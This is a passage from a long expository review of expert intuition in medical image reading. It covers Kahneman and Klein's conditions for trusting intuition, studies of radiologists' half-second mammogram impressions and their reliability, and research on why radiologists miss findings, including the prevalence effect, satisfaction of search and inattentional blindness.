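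These accounts have the same weakness that Wolfe and colleagues see in stories of films that "looked bad". The commanders described their thinking after they knew how the event had turned out, and nobody counted how often an uneasy feeling led to a needless retreat. The interviews are good evidence that experienced commanders seldom compare options, but only weak evidence of how often their first idea is right. The lieutenant's hunch also took time to form and drew on heat, sound and the behaviour of the water, so it came more from a mismatch with expectations than from a glimpse.

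### What counts as fast

The word "fast" covers times that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and experimenters do not always limit the same thing.

| Task | Time allowed or taken | What the limit restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram glimpse | 0.25 to 0.5 s in most studies | Viewing only |
| Prostate scan, single picture | 0.5 s | Viewing only |
| 3D breast film | 1.5 s on average | Viewing only |
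| Single blood cell | 1 s or 5 s | Viewing and deciding |
| Fingerprint fragment (2005) | 1 s | Viewing of the first print |
| Chess position | 5 s | Viewing only |
| Written medical case | 80 s to read, 20 s to answer | Reading and deciding |
| Fire command | Usually under a minute | Deciding, as the fire spreads |
| Polyp photographs | No limit | Nothing |

The written cases come from *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, in which Cortese, Hruska and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of ten gastroenterologists and ten second-year medical students before and after the task. The specialists were quicker and more accurate than the students, especially on the eight easy cases, in which all the information pointed to the same diagnosis. The 80 seconds of reading allowed time for a good deal of ordinary reasoning, and an expert who answered promptly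 may have finished reasoning before the question appeared, although researchers often describe such diagnoses as intuitive.

In a half-second glimpse, by contrast, the viewer gets one or two fixations and cannot go back to check anything. Researchers therefore can't infer from a slower task that experts perceive a whole image at once, or from glimpses that they decide well in a minute. A fast answer may come from a wide first look, quick recognition of one attended object, or an efficient search. In all these fields, practice made the experts faster, mainly with the kind of material they practised on.

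### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in 2009 published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, and the expert gets an answer without knowing where it came from. On that view, an intuition can only be as good as the learning behind it, and they set two conditions for trusting one.

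Experts can develop sound intuitions only if their environment has stable, learnable relationships between the signs they can perceive and what happens next. They also need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those relationships. Chess meets both conditions, and firefighting mostly does. Picking individual shares and forecasting politics years ahead fail the first, so decades of experience produce confidence without skill. An environment can also be regular but uncertain, as in poker, where good players have sound intuitions but still lose many hands.

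Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, but who had trouble saying how. Interviewers went through particular cases with them and compiled a list of cues, some missing from the textbooks and some the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses could learn from experience because a sick baby's decline or recovery soon showed whether they had been right.

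People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for recognising typhoid in patients before they had any symptoms. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

In both stories the expert would have felt sure. Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on that feeling, because confidence depends mostly on how consistent the available information is, and a consistent account can rest on poor evidence. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched candidates for officer training solve a group problem and rated their potential. Reports from the training school showed that the ratings were almost useless, yet he and his colleagues felt just as certain about the next group.

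Confidence is sometimes a sign of accuracy. The students whom DiGirolamo and colleagues trained on skin tissue did better when they said they knew the answer, but they had just had immediate correction on the same kind of image. Kahneman and Klein would expect confidence to be informative under those conditions.

### Screening mammography under the same conditions

When a cancer is visible, mammograms meet the first condition, as radiologists' results in ordinary reading show. The signs of future cancer in a clear mammogram are much weaker cues, for software as well as for radiologists. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to beat people when cues are weak, because a program applies them the same way every time.

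Feedback is the harder condition to meet. At American rates for 2D images, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year recalls about 515 women. Further tests show within weeks that 26 or 27 of them have cancer and about 490 do not. This gives the radiologist plenty of feedback on false alarms, provided that someone sends back the results.

Of the other 4,485 women, who are sent home, about four will have a cancer that comes to light within a year. More cancers will surface at the next screening, which may be two or three years away. By then the radiologist has read thousands of other mammograms and may never hear about the case. Missing a subtle cancer therefore feels the same to the radiologist as correctly passing a healthy woman. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions almost at once, with radiologists,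 who learn little about the disease they fail to detect.

The delay makes it hard to see how anyone could learn from experience to sense cancer years ahead. No clinic tells radiologists which of the mammograms they passed as clear three years ago came from women who now have cancer, at least not often enough to train perception. But radiologists could have learned some of the signal from the cancers they find, because the same set of images also shows the tissue around the cancer and the whole opposite breast, and the biopsy result labels all of the images. If that tissue shares a texture with the tissue of women who will later have cancer, radiologists could recognise the texture without any feedback on clear mammograms. That would also fit their scores, which are higher for the opposite breast than for mammograms taken three years before a cancer.

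Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals often have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, and don't notice where it stops. Screening radiologists, for example, get feedback from thousands of biopsies on whether visible masses are malignant, but almost none on their feeling that a clear breast "looks bad". The second kind of judgement can feel just as certain as the first, so neither the radiologist nor the patient can tell from the strength of the feeling how far to rely on it.

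## How far one glimpse can be trusted

A reader's certainty is a poor guide to whether a hunch is right. A more useful check is to show the reader the same image twice and see whether they have the same hunch both times. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* with 36 radiologists and three breast physicians, who each read more than 2,000 mammograms a year.

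The readers saw 160 mammograms for half a second each and rated them from 0 (clearly normal) to 100 (clearly abnormal). A quarter of the images showed cancers, with a median size of 10 mm, that one of two screening radiologists had missed. Half were earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with cancer, and half of those had signs visible in hindsight. The rest came from healthy women. About seven weeks later, the readers rated the same images in a new order.

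As a group, the readers did about equally well in both sessions. The last column of the table shows how closely their AUCs in the two sessions matched.

| Images compared with the normal ones | Mean AUC, first session | Mean AUC, second session | Correlation between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Priors with signs visible in hindsight | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Priors with no visible signs | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

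A reader's AUC can stay steady from one session to the next even if the cancers they pick out change. For example, they could find 25 of the 40 cancers in each session, with only 15 or so in common.

### Agreement with oneself

To measure agreement on individual images, Gandomkar and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Suppose that each rating is the sum of two things: how suspicious the image generally looks to that reader, and a random error that differs every time. The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the images:

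ICC = variance between images ÷ (variance between images + variance of the error)

A reader who gave each image the same rating both times would have an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1, and one who moved the slider at random would have an ICC of about 0. Researchers often treat 0.6 as the minimum for a usable measurement, 0.75 as good and 0.9 as excellent.

The median reader had an ICC of 0.52, so about half of the variation in that reader's ratings was noise. Thirteen of the 39 readers reached 0.6, and three exceeded 0.7. Gandomkar and colleagues write that nobody reached 0.75, although their table lists a highest value of 0.756. If ratings followed bell curves, an image that a typical reader placed in the most suspicious quarter in the first session would have had about a 49% chance of being placed there again in the second, compared with 25% by chance.

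The ICC also depends on the mix of images. Images vary more when a quarter of them show cancer than in a normal day's batch, where nearly every woman is healthy, so the same readers would probably have a lower ICC there.

### Noisy readers and a stable average

Different readers agreed with one another even less, with an ICC of 0.31, and some pairs agreed no more than would be expected by chance. But when Gandomkar and colleagues averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, the averages from the two sessions agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.96.

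These three figures are consistent with one another. About 31% of the variation in a single rating reflects how suspicious the image looks to readers in general. Readers agree with themselves at 0.52, so another 21% is a personal response that the same reader tends to repeat. The remaining 48% is noise. Averaging over 39 readers leaves the shared part as it was and divides the other two by 39, so the two sets of averages should agree at

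(0.31 + 0.21/39) ÷ (0.31 + 0.21/39 + 0.48/39) = 0.96

The arithmetic is rough because the ICCs come from separate calculations, but its result matches the measured value. So the image contains something stable that radiologists respond to, but a single rating measures it poorly. This also helps explain how Siviengphanom and colleagues could predict first impressions from grey-level statistics, since they used ratings averaged over 13 readers.

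By the same reasoning, a clinic would have to average about seven readers' glimpses for good reliability (0.75) and about 20 for excellent reliability (0.9). Averaging removes only the noise, though. If a harmless pattern of tissue looks suspicious to most radiologists, the average will be wrong about it every time. In the 2021 study that compared glimpses with ordinary reading, Gandomkar and colleagues found that the average of 19 radiologists' glimpse ratings had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a typical radiologist's. That is still below the 0.90 that a typical radiologist in the group reached alone on the same cases without a time limit.

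The short exposure is probably not the only source of the noise. In 2019, Evans and colleagues asked readers to rate breast density after a half-second look. The intraclass correlations between readers were 0.65 and 0.56, about twice the figure for abnormality ratings. The density and abnormality ratings came from different images, but readers apparently judge density much more consistently than abnormality.

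### Strong alarms and quiet first looks

Readers might still be able to trust a first impression when it is extreme. For each reader and session, Gandomkar and colleagues took the 20 images with the highest ratings and the 20 with the lowest. A random 20 would contain, on average, five of each type.

Among the 20 images rated most suspicious, about 11 were cancers and two were normal. Among the 20 rated least suspicious, about five were cancers and four were normal, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.072). A very high rating was therefore informative, but an image with a very low rating was no less likely to show cancer than a random image from the set. Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists to keep searching when an image looks normal at first.

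The two-bell-curve model does not predict this lopsided result. With the AUCs in the table above, it predicts about ten cancers and two normal images in the top 20, close to what happened. In the bottom 20, it predicts about two cancers and eight normal images. The five cancers observed there suggest that cancers vary more than normal images do, with some producing a strong impression and others none. Ties may also have contributed. If a reader set the slider to 0 for more than 20 images, the choice of which ones counted as the lowest 20 was arbitrary.

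The healthy images in this experiment were also unusually clean. Radiologists had checked that they contained no benign lumps or suspicious areas, which are common in screening and might also look abnormal at a glance. A strong first impression would probably be wrong more often in a clinic.

### Whether a few images carry the signal

A noisy signal could come from many images that each stand out some of the time, or from a few that always stand out. The evidence falls between these two possibilities. Only four cancers were in the most suspicious quarter in more than three-quarters of the sessions. Another 20 images (14 cancers and six priors) were in that quarter in more than half. Those 24 images made up 15% of the set and filled 41% of the places in that quarter. Without them, readers still scored above chance on all three comparisons.

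Gandomkar and colleagues also removed the ten images with the highest average rating from each abnormal group.

| Images compared with the normal ones | Median AUC, all 40 images | Median AUC without the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Priors with signs visible in hindsight | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Priors with no visible signs | 0.55 | 0.50 |

For the priors with no visible signs, performance fell to chance (p = 0.10). This doesn't show that ten odd-looking images produced the whole effect, because trimming only one group is a harsh test, as it was in Brennan's experiment. If two groups of healthy images were identical, readers would have an AUC of 0.50, and removing the ten most suspicious images from one group would lower it to about 0.44 or 0.45, given how much readers' ratings have in common. The actual drops were 0.04 or 0.05, about what the trimming alone would cause.

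The result therefore does not show whether the signal in these priors is concentrated in a few women or spread thinly over many. It does confirm the earlier experiments' finding that the signal is small.

### Differences between readers

Readers' AUCs for cancers ranged from 0.47, which is no better than guessing, to 0.87. Gandomkar and colleagues averaged each reader's AUCs over all three comparisons and both sessions, and called the top third "Gist Experts". These readers were more self-consistent than the rest, with a median ICC of 0.63 compared with 0.50.

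This is less of a discovery than it may seem, because the AUC and the ICC came from the same sessions and less noise in a reader's ratings raises both. A stronger test would select the experts on one set of images and measure their consistency on another. The experts also agreed with one another about as much as the other readers did (0.32 compared with 0.30), so they do not seem to share a more exact idea of what looks abnormal.

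It is hard to predict who will be good at judging mammograms from one glimpse. The Gist Experts spent a median of 25% of their time on diagnostic mammograms, and the others 2.5%. That would make sense if feedback builds the skill, since diagnostic work provides it quickly. But this was the only significant difference in 18 comparisons between the groups, and one could easily arise by chance. Of 39 correlations between the readers' AUCs and 13 measures of experience and workload, two reached significance, about what chance would produce. Both involved the AUC for cancers, which correlated with the number of screening cases read each week (r = 0.33) and the number of biopsies performed in the past year (r = 0.32).

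The 2019 study gives better evidence that reading volume matters. Its 15 least reliable readers all read fewer than 2,500 mammograms a year. Gandomkar's readers all read more than 2,000, and the median reader saw about 200 screening cases a week, so most read far more than that. Volume may matter less beyond a few thousand mammograms a year, though neither study tested this directly.

Radiologists who do well in a glimpse test are not necessarily good at ordinary reading. Among the 19 radiologists in the 2021 study, the correlation between AUCs in the two tasks was 0.18 (p = 0.45). Weekly hours, weekly cases and years of reading mammograms were related to the radiologists' ordinary reading but not to their glimpse scores. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may need different skills. But with 19 readers, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about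 −0.3 to 0.6, so there could still be a substantial link.

### Adding a glimpse to a full reading

If a glimpse provides information that careful inspection misses, combining the two should help even though the glimpse is much less accurate. In the 2021 study, Gandomkar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the radiologist's ordinary rating for each of the 60 cases, from 1 (no significant abnormality) to 5 (malignant), by the same radiologist's glimpse rating, from 0 to 100.

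This rule is crude. A case that the radiologist judged normal after careful reading but rated 90 at a glimpse would score 90, while a case judged malignant but rated 10 at a glimpse would score only 50. Still, the combined score was better than the ordinary rating for nearly all the readers and worse for only two. The AUC rose by about 3% on average, and for the average of all 19 readers it rose from 0.93 to 0.96.

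Some of that gain may come from the difference in rating scales. A five-point scale gives many cases the same score, so any extra information will help to rank them. If the radiologists had also rated the cases from 0 to 100 after their careful reading, they might have separated some of those tied cases themselves. The set also contained only 19 cancers, all of which one of two screening radiologists had missed.

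Among healthy cases, a glimpse rating 50 points higher went with an ordinary rating about 0.85 higher. Gandomkar and colleagues suspect that the gist may also contribute to false alarms. The data cannot show whether the first impression influenced the later reading or whether the same harmless features looked suspicious both times.

### Adding a glimpse to a computer program

In the study's second experiment, 53 radiologists glimpsed 80 cases: 20 cancers, 40 benign findings and 20 normal cases. A deep-learning program (a neural network with many layers) scored the same cases. It scans a mammogram patch by patch for masses and calcifications, then combines its findings into one score for the image. Gandomkar and colleagues expected it to rely mostly on local signs of cancer, so they thought a global impression might add something.

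They fed the program's score and the glimpse rating into a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two classes from examples. They trained it on 79 cases, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every case. Using the average glimpse rating of all 53 radiologists, they got these results:

| Source of the score | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average glimpse rating | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
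| Program | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.94 |

No clinic could have 53 radiologists glance at every mammogram, so the results for single readers are more relevant. When the support vector machine used one radiologist's glimpses, the AUC rose by about 3% on average. It rose for 34 of the 53 radiologists, including all those whose own glimpse AUC was at least about 0.635, and fell by up to 6% for others.

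A hospital would therefore have to test each radiologist first and train the method separately for each one. The 2021 study could not show whether a radiologist who did well once would do well again. The later finding that readers' AUCs for cancers correlated at 0.62 between sessions is somewhat encouraging, but those readers saw the same images both times. A radiologist whose idea of "abnormal" happened to suit those 160 images would do well both times but might do worse on other images.

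The experiment also provides little evidence about current software. HealthDay's *AI Systems Can Potentially Flag Breast Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) reports a study of three commercial programs on 88,963 examinations from 31,394 people in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Can AI Provide an Early Alert for Breast Cancer Before Diagnosis*, the programs could flag up to 19.7% of breast cancer patients six years before diagnosis, at a specificity of 90%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43, roughly twice what radiologists achieved from a glimpse three years before diagnosis. Glimpses might add less to programs that already detect such early signs.

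### Ten thousand women

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening, 50 of them have cancer (close to the American rate), and the reader uses a neutral criterion. At a d′ of 1, the figure usually given for a glimpse, the hit rate is Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the false-alarm rate is 31%. The reader finds about 35 of the 50 cancers and raises about 3,070 false alarms.

Wolfe and colleagues estimate that ordinary screening has a d′ of about 2.9. At that value, the same calculation gives 46 detected cancers and about 730 false alarms. The table also includes two lower estimates: a d′ of 0.54, implied by the AUC of the 2013 radiologists after a half-second view, and a d′ of 2.4, calculated from American screening results.

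| Type of reading | d′ | Cancers found (of 50) | False alarms (of 9,950) | Flagged women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse, from the 2013 AUC | 0.54 | 30 | 3,920 | 1 in 130 |
| Glimpse, usual figure | 1.0 | 35 | 3,070 | 1 in 90 |
| Ordinary reading, American results | 2.4 | 44 | 1,150 | 1 in 27 |
| Ordinary reading, higher estimate | 2.9 | 46 | 730 | 1 in 17 |

The difference between finding 35 cancers and 46 understates how much worse the half-second glimpse is, because the glimpse also produces more false alarms. If limited to 730 false alarms, the glimpsing reader would need a much stricter threshold and would find only about 16 of the 50 cancers. To find 46, the reader would have to flag about 6,700 healthy women, two-thirds of everyone screened.

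The higher estimate for ordinary reading, a d′ of 2.9, is generous. A reader with that d′ and no bias toward either answer would miss 7% of cancers, but Evans and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on the opposite breast, cite studies in which North American radiologists missed 20–30%.

The bell-curve model also overstates how reassuring it is when a glimpse raises no suspicion. At a d′ of 1, about 15 of the 6,895 unflagged women would have cancer, less than half the average risk. But Gandomkar's readers gave their lowest ratings to cancers at least as often as to healthy breasts, so the women whose images look most normal may be no safer than the rest.

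Readers' strongest suspicions would be more useful. About 11 of the 40 cancers and two of the 40 normal images were among the 20 images a reader found most suspicious. Those proportions might not hold in screening, where cancer is rare and readers tend to become stricter. If they did, about 14 of the 50 women with cancer would be flagged, along with some 500 healthy women. A flagged woman would have a 2.7% chance of having cancer, about five times the average. The other 36 women with cancer would not be flagged.

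## What fast reading misses

A radiologist who acted only on the strongest first impressions would miss most cancers, so radiologists have to find the rest by searching the image. This search also fails often. Waite and colleagues estimate that radiologists make errors in about 4% of all the imaging studies they read in ordinary practice and about 33% of those that contain an abnormality. The second figure has hardly changed in seventy years. Most of these errors are failures to report a visible abnormality.

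### Never looked at, not recognised, or dismissed

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked readers' eyes as they searched chest films for lung nodules, then sorted the misses by what the eyes had done. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, give the shares:

| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never landed on the nodule | 30% |
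| Recognition error | Landed briefly and moved on | 25% |
| Decision error | Stayed long or came back, but the reader did not report it | 45% |

The boundaries between these types are partly a matter of convention. Experimenters have to assume how much of the image a reader takes in with each look. Carmody found that when a film appeared for 300 ms, readers detected half as many nodules 5 degrees from the centre of gaze, so a nodule classed as never looked at may still have been dimly visible. A minimum looking time separates recognition errors from decision errors, and Waite and colleagues put it at 500 to 1,000 ms depending on the type of image.

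A long look also doesn't prove that the reader considered the spot and rejected it. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off for looking time will misclassify some misses. They describe an experiment in which radiologists talked through their search aloud. Fewer misses counted as decision errors when judged by what the radiologists said than when judged by looking time.

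The share of each error type also varies with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common type on chest films but a small proportion on lung CT. In virtual "fly-through" views of the colon, readers mostly made recognition errors and almost never search errors. In 3D breast images, misses of tiny calcifications were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while misses of masses were mainly recognition errors. The 1978 figures are therefore a poor guide to mammography.

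Diagnostic Imaging reports a lung CT study in which radiologists' central gaze covered only 26.7% of the lung tissue in an average of three and a quarter minutes. That area included between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the reader, while a random sample of lung tissue that size would have contained about 42. Something was guiding their eyes, perhaps peripheral vision or knowledge of where nodules usually grow. Of the nodules their gaze covered, the weakest reader recognised 47% and the strongest 83%, so many nodules would have gone unreported even if the readers had directed their gaze better.

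### When cancer is rare

Cancer is far more common in the image sets used in glimpse experiments than in a clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured how rarity affects ordinary reading. They chose 50 cases with cancer and 50 from women who stayed healthy for at least two years. Over nine months they slipped the cases, under invented names, into a hospital's normal screening work. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read the cases, one radiologist per case, and none reported noticing a planted case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

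| | Ordinary screening (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ (calculated from the rows above) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion c (calculated likewise) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists' criterion was stricter by 0.44 in the clinic. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also appears in laboratory search tasks with ordinary objects. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when targets appeared in one in a hundred displays instead of half of them.

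A stricter criterion does not account for all the extra misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.79 while false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen only from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the increase implies that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic. But the clinical figures come from 50 readings of each kind, so the difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.3 and could be due to chance. The fall in false alarms was not statistically significant either. In an earlier laboratory study by Gur's group, prevalence had no effect on AUC.

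The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder with apparently real patients, but a clinic may also bring interruptions and a queue of waiting cases. Their best evidence that the missed cancers were findable is that all six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic. If each reader had independently missed 30% of cancers, all six would have found only about two of the 15. At least one of the six found each of the other eight, but that is weaker evidence, since a cancer has to be very hard to find for all six to miss it.

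Rarity probably affects a first impression in the same way. If a reader with a glimpse d′ of 1 starts with a neutral criterion and raises it by 0.44, the hit rate drops from 69% to 52% and the false-alarm rate from 31% to 17%. Hit rates in glimpse experiments are therefore probably higher than they would be in a clinic, even if d′ is about right. Rarity also affects the later search, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

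### Finding one abnormality and missing another

A radiologist who finds one abnormality is more likely to miss a second one in the same image. This is called satisfaction of search, after a 1960s theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) found that radiologists detected real abnormalities less accurately when the image also contained an artificial lung nodule. The images were otherwise identical, so the added nodule must have caused the difference.

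Early stopping was not an obvious explanation for these misses. In Berbaum's *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), radiologists spent 7.8 seconds looking at the abnormalities they missed when the film contained an added nodule and 7.5 seconds when it did not. In an experiment by Samuel's group, which Adamo and colleagues describe, readers' eyes had landed on about 90% of the missed abnormalities. Researchers therefore proposed two other explanations. One is that finding a nodule primes the reader to look for more nodules and to overlook things that look different. The other is that keeping the first finding in mind uses up attention and memory that the reader needs to recognise a second.

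Later work raised doubts about the effect. In Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues' *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule had no effect on how accurately they detected other abnormalities (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report any (p < 0.001). Krupinski found a similar pattern in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. When a nodule was present, true reports fell from 39% to 33% and false reports from 10% to 5%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it, so the readers had become stricter but no worse at telling disease from normal tissue. Reanalysis of the early film studies found the same reluctance, but also a loss of accuracy. Berbaum and colleagues could not explain why the effect had changed.

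Psychologists who studied the effect with simple shapes also overestimated it at first. They compared how often people found a faint target when it was the only one with how often they found it after finding an obvious one. The second measure excludes the trials on which people found the faint target first, when it was easiest to see. The remaining faint targets are harder to see than average, so detection looks worse even if finding the obvious target doesn't impair it.

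Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, corrected for this. Their volunteers looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests, where some faces were obvious and others faint. Let p be the chance of finding a faint face when it is alone. Among the trials on which people found both faces, let q be the share on which they found the obvious one first. If finding the obvious face does no harm, people should go on to find the faint one with probability

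pq ÷ (pq + 1 − p)

The 60 volunteers without medical training found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 46% after an obvious face, where the formula predicts about 55%. Eighteen radiologists found 69% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 47% after an obvious one, where the formula predicts 66%. The correction therefore removes only about 3 percentage points of the effect in each group.

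The experiment also supports the original theory. The untrained volunteers searched for 12.8 seconds in total when they found the obvious face but missed the faint one, and for 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was the only one in the picture. Those who searched longer after a first find tended to lose less accuracy (r = −0.32). The time limit, which averaged 30 seconds a picture, may have encouraged people to stop. Because of a programming error, the experimenters could not separate the radiologists' search time from their answering time. The radiologists also had no special experience with faces in forests, so the result is weak evidence of how much their training protects them at work.

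In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) had 34 people with breast imaging experience and 42 undergraduates search computer-generated breast images for lesions. Participants found 52% of lesions that appeared alone but only 30% of the same lesions when they had already found another. The effect was as large in the experienced group as in the undergraduates. However, the experienced group found no more single lesions than the undergraduates did, and both groups clicked on harmless spots in more than half of the images. The simulated images apparently gave the experienced group little chance to use their skill, so the study can't show whether experience protects against such misses in real mammograms.

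Satisfaction of search happens mostly during the search that follows the first glance, but a strong first impression may trigger it. Readers usually notice the most conspicuous abnormality first, and that finding explains why the image looked abnormal.

### Things nobody is looking for

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible but unexpected while attending to another task. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether it happens to radiologists by asking 24 of them to find lung nodules in five chest CT scans. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five slices. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it. Eye-tracking showed that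 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 untrained people who did the same task also missed it.

In the 1978 classification, most of these misses would be recognition or decision errors. The radiologists were looking for small bright spots, and the gorilla was dark. Laboratory studies show that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are attending to, so the same radiologists might have noticed a large white gorilla.

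Radiologists can also miss signs of disease while searching for something else, which is more worrying than missing a gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review of 14 papers by Hults, Ding and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) failed to report the mass, and 15 (30%) failed to report the lymph nodes. Years of experience made no difference.

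Hults and colleagues doubt that all such results show inattentional blindness in the strict sense, in which the observer has no reason to expect the object. A radiologist who noticed the lymph nodes might have started to look for other surprises, or might have stopped because one finding was enough. In the largest study, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in the heart shadow of a chest film. They were answering an online survey about managing surgical patients that only asked for comments on the case at the end, so some may have seen the gorilla and not mentioned it.

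It is unclear whether expertise helps people notice unexpected things. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. Experts save time by learning which parts of an image to ignore, so they miss what appears there.

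A better sense of gist would probably not have helped radiologists notice the gorilla, because they learn to sense the diseases they see often. Sensing that something is wrong also doesn't identify the cause, and in a scan with ten nodules, the nodules already explain that feeling.

### Reading faster than usual

In a 2015 pilot study, five radiologists each dictated reports on 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and 12 others of similar complexity at twice that pace. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed (10%) and 16 of 60 at double speed (about 27%, p = 0.032). Four of the five did worse when hurried.

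The size of that increase is very uncertain. Each radiologist read 12 cases at each speed, so one or two unusually hard scans could change a reader's result, and the statistical test ignored that each reader contributed several cases. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that the radiologists Muroff and Berlin criticized this literature in general for relying on a few readers and a few cases. In another experiment, 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds, and their false alarms went down under time pressure. They may have become more reluctant to report anything.

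Radiologists also speed up on their own. A reanalysis of six studies found that they spent 9% to 23% less time per case as a session went on. Over sessions of 60 to 100 chest or bone images, they found fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms, but neither rate changed in shorter mammography sessions of 27 or 50 cases.

None of these experiments shortened the first impression, because a radiologist who takes half the usual time over a CT scan still has far more than a second. The radiologist instead has less time to check findings and cover the whole scan. If the first impression contained most of the useful information, halving the time would do little harm. The pilot study suggests that it does a good deal of harm with abdominal scans, though these have hundreds of slices and may depend on search more than mammograms do.

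Forcing people to read at twice their usual pace shows how they perform under pressure. It doesn't show that naturally quick radiologists are careless, since someone who is fast because of long practice may use the time better.

### What the reader expects to find

Radiologists usually know something about the patient before they read an image. The request may mention a cough or a fall, and an earlier report may name a diagnosis. Waite and colleagues describe an analysis by Kim and Mansfield of 656 examinations in which a radiologist's error had delayed a diagnosis. In 42% of them, the radiologist had missed the abnormality for no identifiable reason. In another 42%, the reasons for missing it included a misleading history, satisfaction of search, and "alliterative error" (repeating the mistake in a previous report). The analysis included only known errors, so it can't show how often an earlier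 report led a radiologist to the right answer.

Radiologists can find many more lesions when they know what type to look for. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. Because every patient had lesions, the study can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause in healthy people.

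Expecting the wrong disease has the opposite effect. In another study from the same review, ophthalmologists were asked to rule out a melanoma, and 11 of 12 missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal fragment in the eye. Researchers disagreed as early as the 1980s about whether to search with a diagnosis in mind. Swensson's group argued in 1985 for the value of searching without specific preconceptions, while Berbaum's group reported in 1986 that a tentative diagnosis helps readers detect many kinds of lesion on chest films.

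Directing a radiologist's attention to one organ does not always help them find more abnormalities there. In one experiment, radiologists read abdominal CT scans after being told that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the donor organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they missed more than half of the abnormalities.

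A reader's own first impression may also act as an expectation. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, lists "anchoring" on the initial impression as a cause of missed cancers, but illustrates it with a case instead of an experiment. Gandomkar and colleagues suspected something similar when they linked the gist to false alarms, but their data could not confirm or rule it out.

### Which misses a better first impression could prevent

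Search errors are the most promising target, because a first impression that includes a rough location can send the eyes somewhere they would not have gone. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* provides some evidence that this happens automatically. The experimenters briefly showed chest films before an unrelated visual task. An upright film with a nodule in one lung drew radiologists' attention to that side, but had no such effect on untrained people. An upside-down film drew the radiologists' attention to the opposite side, which a simple account of guidance does not predict.

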